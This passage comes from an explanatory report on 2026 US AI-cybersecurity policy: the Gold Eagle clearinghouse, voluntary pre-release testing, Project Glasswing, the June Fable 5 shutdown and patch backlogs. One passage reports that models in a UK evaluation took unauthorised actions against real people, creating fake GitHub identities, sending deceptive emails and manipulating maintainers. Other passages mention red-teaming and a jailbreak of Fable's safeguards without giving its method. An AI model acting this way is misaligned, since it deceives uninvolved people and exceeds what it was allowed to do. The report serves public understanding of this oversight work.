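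The company first has to choose where to report. For a single flaw, CISA's guidance is to use the ordinary disclosure route, which now means VINCE-NT if the company wants CISA's help. CERT/CC's form for the older platform shows what a coordinator needs to know: the product and version, a technical description, the conditions necessary for an attack, the tools the finder used and, if possible, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. The finder can use a pseudonym and add comments that CERT/CC will not pass to the software's maker.

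This form suits a person with one discovery. It accepts one file of up to ten megabytes, and a report can cover several flaws only if they all affect the same product. A company whose model found 400 flaws in 90 products last week would need something faster, and the government created Gold Eagle for such cases. Its reporting format isn't public, and accounts differ on who may join. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that anyone could send reports, but WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) told water companies that wanted to take part directly to email an application. Perhaps anyone can report a flaw, but only approved participants can share in the other work.

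Gold Eagle's software next checks whether the flaw is real. For the X-ray library, a tester could open the damaged image on an isolated computer and see whether the planted command runs. Other vulnerabilities are harder to confirm because they appear only with unusual settings or on equipment the tester doesn't have. CISA has not explained how much of this work Gold Eagle automates.

Moussouris thinks humans still do most of the validation. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation is "probably a bit outdated", since organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at recognising false findings. His view fits the curl team's recent experience with AI-written reports. But a clearinghouse can't assume that every sender is equally careful. It also has to assess how dangerous a real bug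 is, which can take longer than confirming that it exists.

The next job is to find duplicates. Two other companies may have run similar models on the same library, with one reporting only that a damaged image crashes the library and the other describing a way to steal patient records. If all three reports come from the same mistake in the code, as they may, the volunteers need one report with the best evidence from each. CISA already compared new reports with existing ones before Gold Eagle, but software now does some of this work in bulk.

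A central body is better placed to spot duplicates, because no finder can see everyone else's unpublished reports. But Gold Eagle will miss duplicates among the reports that finders send straight to maintainers. Lorenc doubts that anyone will take a vulnerability to the clearinghouse first, and expects people to use it when they know that a problem needs national coordination. If he is right, volunteer maintainers could receive a merged report from Gold Eagle and still get several reports of the same vulnerability directly from finders.

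Someone then has to rank the flaw against all the others. K&L Gates notes that CERT/CC and CISA already share a ranking method, but in late July the government hadn't said how Gold Eagle would set priorities. Moussouris objects that no single patching order can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. This is a good objection to telling operators what to install first, because a hospital that accepts images from outside clinics should hurry to repair the library, while one with an isolated archive may have more urgent problems. The objection is weaker when applied to ranking flaws before contacting maintainers, since somebody has to decide which case an analyst opens first. The government may be well placed to help with that decision because it knows something about which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are trying to attack.

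If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case for CERT/CC or CISA. Ruggiero mentioned only CERT/CC, whereas CISA presents Gold Eagle as a way to sort reports for its own disclosure programme. Either organisation could plausibly handle a flaw in hospital software. The case may then have to wait for a human analyst, and Moussouris warns that CERT/CC has too few for a programme of this size. It is unclear what happens to a report that does not qualify, though it may still describe a real weakness that needs repair.

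The coordinator contacts the two volunteers and, unless the finder objects, gives them the finder's name. Under CISA's existing procedure, its analysts and the maintainers work out the cause and the risk, then arrange a patch and a publication date. CISA tells the finder about important changes without revealing what the maintainers said in confidence. The companies that build the library into scanners and image archives also need to know, so they can prepare their own updates.

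Gold Eagle could also provide people to help write patches. Volunteer maintainers would have much less to do if they received a tested patch with each vulnerability report. They would still have to check that the patch doesn't break the library for other users, and they might hesitate to accept security code from strangers. The White House mentioned a joint team of engineers but did not say who employs them or how many there are. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that the clearinghouse could also publicise patches that users write for old versions that maintainers no longer support, which could be especially useful to hospitals with ageing equipment.

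The last step is to tell the hospitals. CISA publishes an advisory and a CVE record, sometimes after giving affected users time to test and install the patch. Industry centres can help reach operators. WaterISAC, the centre for water and wastewater companies, says it participates in Gold Eagle and will pass relevant information to its members. A health-sector centre could do the same for hospitals.

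If a hospital can't install the patch quickly, for instance because the scanner's manufacturer hasn't approved it, the warning should explain what else the hospital can do, such as refusing image files from outside until it can install the patch. Lorenc sees giving such advice as an important role for government. Wiley Rein advises that Gold Eagle does not replace the existing channels for reporting incidents, so if an attacker has already used the flaw to enter the hospital's network, the hospital needs to report the attack separately.

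### Why does a university research centre have a role?

SEI is a federally funded research and development centre operated by Carnegie Mellon and sponsored by the Department of War. Such centres do long-term work for the government but are not government agencies. They have to act independently and avoid conflicts of interest, and the rules generally bar them from competing with private companies. This makes them reasonable places to keep trade secrets and unpublished vulnerabilities. A software company might not want a competitor to coordinate its disclosure cases, and it might be just as reluctant to report unpatched flaws directly to an agency that could regulate or investigate it.

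K&L Gates thinks the government deliberately chose a legal structure that companies would trust. Another, simpler explanation is that Treasury had a month to create a clearinghouse and would have struggled to find another organisation as experienced as CERT/CC, which had coordinated disclosures for decades. CISA also already used VINCE for its disclosure programme.

The choice of SEI raises questions about authority because Treasury leads Gold Eagle but the Department of War sponsors SEI. A research centre of this type can work for other agencies only in limited circumstances, and generally not when a private company could supply the same service. K&L Gates therefore advises companies to watch how Treasury formally assigns work to SEI. The contract could determine who sets SEI's priorities, who pays for additional analysts and who may see the reports.

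Confidentiality is the more serious concern. K&L Gates says that SEI must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and that this could conflict with the confidentiality companies expect when they submit a vulnerability. The sponsor is also the parent department of the NSA, which can use software flaws for both defence and offence. There is no public evidence that the NSA takes vulnerabilities from Gold Eagle for intelligence work, but a company considering whether to share an unpatched flaw would want a written rule against it.

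A rule that predates Gold Eagle keeps reports to CISA's disclosure programme out of the government's process for withholding flaws. It should protect a report once CISA opens a disclosure case, but it is less clear what protects a report that Gold Eagle rejects or has not yet sorted, or a flaw that the government finds with its own scans. The government could remove much of this doubt by extending the rule to everything that outsiders send to Gold Eagle.

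The move to VINCE-NT may also weaken Carnegie Mellon's role as an intermediary. The university hosts the older VINCE, but CERT/CC says in its notice that CISA is launching the new platform and does not say who will host it. Finders who trust the university more than the government may prefer to keep reporting to CERT/CC through the older platform, even though CISA won't accept their reports there.

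### Should Treasury be in charge?

The order put Treasury in charge, and CyberScoop reported at the launch that Treasury would manage Gold Eagle. Its day-to-day management is less certain. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named an agency to run daily operations. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, while Wiley Rein described Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

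Treasury's close work with banks is a relevant strength, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. A bank that has scanned its systems with a powerful model could know which flaws matter and how hard they are to repair. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent emphasised protecting financial institutions, and K&L Gates expects banks to be among the first companies that Gold Eagle approaches. Starting with one industry could make the system easier to test. But the clearinghouse is supposed to serve every infrastructure sector, and the priorities of large banks may not match those of rural hospitals or volunteer programmers.

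Moussouris doubts that Treasury can win the necessary trust. She told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, but Treasury lacks those relationships and has no experience coordinating disclosures. A maintainer who gets an alarming message from an unfamiliar sender may wonder whether it is genuine. Gold Eagle partly avoids this problem by sending disclosure cases through VINCE, where maintainers deal with coordinators they already know. Treasury's inexperience matters more for decisions about priorities and money than for disclosure.

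Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, opposes the whole arrangement. He believes that private companies are already doing the work well and that any government role belongs to CISA, because Congress gave it that responsibility. He wants the administration to hire more people there and rebuild its relationships with industry. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, likewise questions why the government did not give more resources to existing organisations. Private coordination projects such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena had also already started shortly before Gold Eagle.

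CISA may have lost too much capacity to manage a large new programme quickly, which is a plausible reason for putting another department in charge. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration had cut the agency's staff, ended an important arrangement for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The JCDC, CISA's unit for joint work with companies, had already lost much of its support staff.

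Although Treasury leads Gold Eagle, CISA still runs a disclosure programme, publishes advisories and advises infrastructure operators, and Gold Eagle is likely to send it more cases. Treasury officials can settle disputes about priorities, but CISA still needs experienced analysts who know how to get manufacturers to respond. If the government chose Treasury because CISA was short of staff, it would still have to fix that shortage for Gold Eagle to succeed.

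Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, was more positive, telling GovCIO Media & Research that Gold Eagle was a step in the right direction. He thinks it could help local governments and other small operators that lack the resources to find and investigate new flaws themselves. That argument supports having a clearinghouse, but not specifically one run by Treasury. Several of the private experts have an interest in the outcome. Lorenc's company runs one of the private alternatives, and Moussouris's company advises organisations on vulnerability disclosure. Their criticisms are still useful because most concern practical problems that the government could address by publishing rules or results.

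### Results and missing information

The government appears to have published no results by early December 2026. In July, the White House said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers. Cybersecurity Dive reported a month later that the programme's value was still unclear. The public doesn't know how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates or false, how many became disclosure cases, or whether any led to a patch.

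The list of participants is also mostly secret. Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies and referred only to "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Anthropic has said it would participate, and WaterISAC has said it already does. Without a fuller list, maintainers can't tell whether open-source developers have much influence over the system, and outsiders can't judge how much scanning it could realistically coordinate.

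The missing rules about data may do more to discourage participation. Companies need to know who can read a report, how long Gold Eagle keeps it, when it may reach another agency and whether a regulator can use it against them. By late July, the government had published no guidance on confidentiality or data sharing for the clearinghouse. Responding to the August release, Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was still little detail about protection for companies. That lack of detail could make them reluctant to report, especially when no patch is available. A senior White House official also said that Gold Eagle depends on the legal protections in the 2015 Sharing Act, which were then due to expire at the end of September. The risk of theft is just as important, since a store of unpatched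 flaws is an obvious target.

Some secrecy is justified because a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and naming every contributing company could discourage some from joining. But the government could publish totals without revealing either. Moussouris recommends measuring how many flaws get repaired, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, before and after the programme starts. If Treasury did not collect these figures before July, disclosure cases recorded in VINCE since 2020 could provide some of the earlier data.

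The number of incoming reports would be the easiest figure to publish but the least informative, because better AI models will increase it whether or not Gold Eagle works. In the X-ray example, a useful record would show that the two volunteers received one report instead of three, how long they took to release a patch, and how many hospitals were still exposed a month later.

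## How do AI developers and governments look for vulnerabilities together?

Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that somebody has already found. AI developers and governments also work together earlier than that. Developers let government agencies test how well a new model can hack. They also give powerful models to selected organisations, which use them to search important software for flaws before attackers have comparable models.

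Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 makes both kinds of work voluntary. Yet the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after President Trump signed the order.

### What Section 3 asks of developers

The order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, in consultation with White House officials and NIST. The benchmark is a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers could use the framework to work with the government on those models.

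Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to fifty security companies on 1 May. It can first ask the government whether the order covers the model. If it does, the developer can give agencies access up to 30 days earlier, from 1 April. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer and the government choose together which "trusted partners" get the model on 1 May. The public may get it later, but the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

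Agencies that receive a model must meet "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and guard against insiders who might leak the model. The Federal Register text leaves the details to the framework and doesn't specify what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the tests. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so on paper a developer can refuse the tests, or take them and release the model anyway.

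A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers could train their models to get the score they want on published tests. But if it is secret, a small company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate".

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the administration had finished the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

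Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from unnamed sources. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, which developers don't offer for download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Developers are supposed to submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review it. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's employees may face limits on using it. Those limits would be a significant drawback for a company that uses new models in its own work before releasing them.

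Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework, even though testing before release would be especially useful for them. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to volunteer for a US government review. American open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

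In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the August preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. Secrecy is harder to justify for the framework than for the benchmark, since attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or who chooses the trusted partners.

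Later that month, six companies signed further voluntary commitments at the White House, covering independent audits and internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation.

### How government institutes test models

Some of this testing began before the order. The Commerce Department's CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*.

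Testers can remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, because an attacker who gets past its refusal to write an exploit will have its full ability. They can then restore the safeguards and try to defeat them. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking tasks.

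Testing can itself cause trouble. In July 2026, the UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards for an evaluation. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate software maintainers. Nolan reported that the institute disclosed the incident publicly and began building network controls and live monitoring. Realistic tests are useful because attackers also work on the open internet, but the maintainers had not agreed to take part.

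### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest known effort to use a restricted model for defence. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave the model to a group of organisations instead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike among the first partners. More than 40 others got access.

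Partners ran Anthropic's Mythos model on their own code, shared methods with one another and worked with outside companies to check its findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The total shows how much a strong model can find in code that skilled people have examined for years, but not how many of the flaws have been repaired. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching them now takes longer than finding them.

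Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings confidential. In May, Anthropic let them share those findings publicly, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. This was useful because one partner's discovery can help another company find the same mistake in its own software.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. The expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had few members in the first group. Many of the new partners maintain code that other companies and governments rely on. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had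 to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because a careless partner could let people who would misuse the model gain access to it.

The US National Security Agency was also testing Mythos in April, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

OpenAI has a comparable programme for its specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In April it briefed US federal agencies, worked with state governments to get them access, and began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership so they could be vetted and signed up. These briefings focused on governments, whereas most of the Glasswing partners Anthropic has named are companies. Google joined Glasswing and so used a competitor's model, but its researchers have also used its own AI agent, Big Sleep,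 to look for flaws in widely used software since 2024.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to everyone. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

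Two days later, Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

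Anthropic did not do so, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access that evening.

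The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown the report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

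The government never published a technical case for its decision. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. This is a better argument than one based on the jailbreak alone, since a narrow bypass that matters little on its own might still be a warning about a model with unusually dangerous abilities behind its safeguards. But it is a stronger reason to ask for more tests than to shut out every foreign user within hours.

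Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

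### What law did the government use?

Lutnick relied on export-control law, not on the executive order. The Commerce Department can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

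The letter cited two legal authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this regulation covers particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

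A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export, and Congress has been considering a bill that would let the department regulate such use. The government could argue that access is an export because a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program doesn't count as an export under the same rules, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

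The government had a stronger case for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because they do receive the technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, though he wrote about the order in Lawfare before the letter became public. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

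Section 3(c) of the order did little to help Anthropic. It prevents officials from reading a licensing requirement into Section 3, but Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A developer can therefore follow the voluntary process exactly and still receive an export-control letter.

### How voluntary is the cooperation?

When the order came out, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" on developers. OpenAI's next release suggested that it might. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model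 release* (2026). OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic shutdown, so fear of a similar shutdown can't explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI knew about the shutdown by the time it agreed to the limits.

The terms for restoring Anthropic's models also look more like supervision than a favour between partners. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models. According to DW, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It describes these promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, and might have made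 many of them anyway.

Some developers faced more pressure than others. Meta had still not signed a testing agreement on 24 June, when the White House was publicly urging it to (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), and it appears to have faced no penalty. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which suggests that developers have less freedom to refuse as their models get better at hacking. The arrangement is legally voluntary, but the leading developers have good reason to think that refusing would harm them.

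Anthropic wants government officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. That would arguably be stricter than the present arrangement, since officials could openly forbid a release. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do, and would have a decision they could challenge.

### Who gets to defend themselves first?

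The best reason to restrict a model like Mythos is to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison accepted the need for a delay. Selective access can also protect people who never receive the model. If Apple uses it to find and fix a flaw in the iPhone, every owner who installs the update benefits. Giving the model to every iPhone owner would add little protection and would also give it to criminals.

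This works well for widely used products whose makers can update them, but less well for a town's custom-built payment system or a hospital's old scheduling software, which no large company is going to search. A small organisation can use weaker public models, and Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report suggest these already find some real vulnerabilities. But they will miss flaws that Mythos can find, and a criminal who later gets a model like Mythos may find those first. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, whereas Glasswing had announced about 200 partners by June.

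Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible when access is scarce, but it favours organisations that already have large security teams. Security companies with early access also gain a commercial advantage, because they can learn to build products around the model before their competitors have seen it. The order partly covers the needs of smaller organisations in section 2(c), which directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations would also need people who can use the tools and fix the vulnerabilities they find.

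When the government helps choose who gets access, it can also exclude foreign defenders. Anthropic had deliberately included partners in more than 15 countries, but the organisations that Lutnick first approved on 26 June were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The shutdown had also cut off defenders in allied countries. This protected Americans less than it might seem to, because American companies run foreign software and foreign maintainers look after code that American hospitals and banks depend on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that access decisions are moving from open politics into the national security system. A foreign maintainer left off the government's list may never learn why and has nobody to appeal to.

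## Can software be fixed as fast as AI finds flaws in it?

So far, AI has found software flaws faster than people have fixed them. Early access to a strong model helps defenders only if somebody fixes what it finds, and during 2026 the number of unfixed findings grew. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the company knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Maintainers are only partly responsible for that gap, because most of the findings had never reached them.

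### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) provides the most detailed public count of flaws found by AI, covering a year of searching open-source code with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
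| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings sent to maintainers with the firms' confirmation |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

Six outside firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, and they confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. That figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The programme also gives priority to findings that look critical or serious, so the 31,590 candidates that nobody outside has reviewed may contain more mistakes. The rate comes from one company with a strong model and careful procedures, and the invented flaws that JFrog uncovered show that other finders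 can do much worse.

The largest drop comes before maintainers are involved, since the outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. They had also confirmed over 4,000 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of those were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Meanwhile, the maintainers don't know they need to write patches. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited vulnerabilities, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws independently, and worries that attackers will exploit some of them before Anthropic reports them.

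Anthropic now sends most of its reports without outside review, sometimes because maintainers ask for them in that form. This gets the information out sooner, but it leaves the maintainer to work out whether the flaw is real and can also create duplicates. *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws in November after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. Duplicates will be far more common among dozens of unconnected finders than at one company with a single list.

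By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Katie Moussouris was still citing these figures in July because Anthropic had not updated the page. In the 164 days after 22 May, Anthropic reported another 3,491 vulnerabilities and learned of 532 more patches, or roughly 150 reports and 23 patches a week. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

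The final repair rate will be higher than 12%, because patches take time and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic may also not notice every fix, and some reports describe false alarms or bugs that don't need fixing. Maintainers seem to fix severe flaws somewhat faster. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, according to the company's update as quoted by longform.social. But several maintainers had already told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

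### How quickly do attackers and operators act?

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is released. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. In 2018, Google's average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

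The negative number covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can pull down the average. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, so it leans towards capable attackers. It attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures rather than to AI. AI may have more effect after a flaw becomes public, since attackers can now use it to create an exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

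Even when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, quick patching can stop later attacks. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a fix was available, and three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Operators who installed the update promptly were better protected against the later groups.

Many operators don't install updates promptly, even for flaws that criminals are already using. CISA lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws affecting them, down from 38% the year before, as CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only completed repairs, since most of the flaws were never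 fully repaired.

This evidence is broader than Mandiant's. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the security company Qualys alone contributed over a billion anonymised repair records, collected across four editions of Verizon's report. But the evidence predates the surge in flaws found with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Operators were already slowing down as their workload grew. The median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, according to Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, and every patch that results from AI-assisted searching will add to that workload.

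### What screening can do

Better sorting of reports won't be enough, as an example with invented numbers helps to show. Suppose the maintainers of a large group of projects receive 1,000 vulnerability reports a week, of which 600 are duplicates and another 80 are invalid. That leaves 320 real, distinct flaws. If the maintainers fix 200 of them, the backlog grows by 120 a week, or 6,240 a year.

A clearinghouse that screened perfectly would remove 680 bad reports a week before they reached the maintainers, who would still have 320 real flaws to fix. Screening slows the backlog's growth only if the maintainers spend the time they save on repairs. If rejecting a bad report takes 15 minutes and fixing a real flaw takes five hours, perfect screening saves 170 hours a week, enough for 34 more fixes. The backlog would then grow by 86 a week instead of 120. Screening alone would stop the growth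 only if each bad report took the maintainers about 53 minutes to reject.

That might be realistic for convincing but false reports, which can take a skilled person hours to disprove. It is less likely for duplicates, which someone who knows the project may recognise at once. Screening therefore helps most at projects that receive convincing false reports. Excess reports can be a severe burden, and the Center for Internet Security blames them for the closure of reporting programmes at curl and at HackerOne, whose Internet Bug Bounty paid people for finding flaws in open-source software. Projects whose reports are mostly real need more people to write and test patches.

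Screening also has to keep up with better models. If the number of reports grew to 2,000 a week with the same mixture, perfect screening would still leave 640 real flaws a week, and the backlog would grow by 440 a week at the original rate of repair. Maintainers who can't fix every flaw have to decide which ones will wait.

### How do organisations decide what to fix first?

Many organisations used to rank flaws mainly by a severity score, which describes the flaw but includes little information about where the software runs. CERT/CC's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a few questions and a table that lists a decision for each combination of answers. Maintainers, operators and coordinators use different tables because they make different decisions.

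For an operator with a patch to install, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* asks four questions:

- **Exploitation:** are attackers using the flaw, is there only a public demonstration or known method, or is there neither?
- **Exposure:** is the system open to the internet, partly restricted, or on a tightly controlled network?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate everything from finding targets to breaking in?
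- **Human impact:** how badly could an attack injure people or stop the organisation from doing its work?

Each of the 72 combinations leads to one of four decisions. The operator can defer the patch, install it at the next scheduled maintenance, install it "out-of-cycle" at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, or act immediately, even if that means pausing normal work. An operator can also lower the priority without a patch, for instance by reducing exposure with a firewall rule, though this works only until somebody changes the rule.

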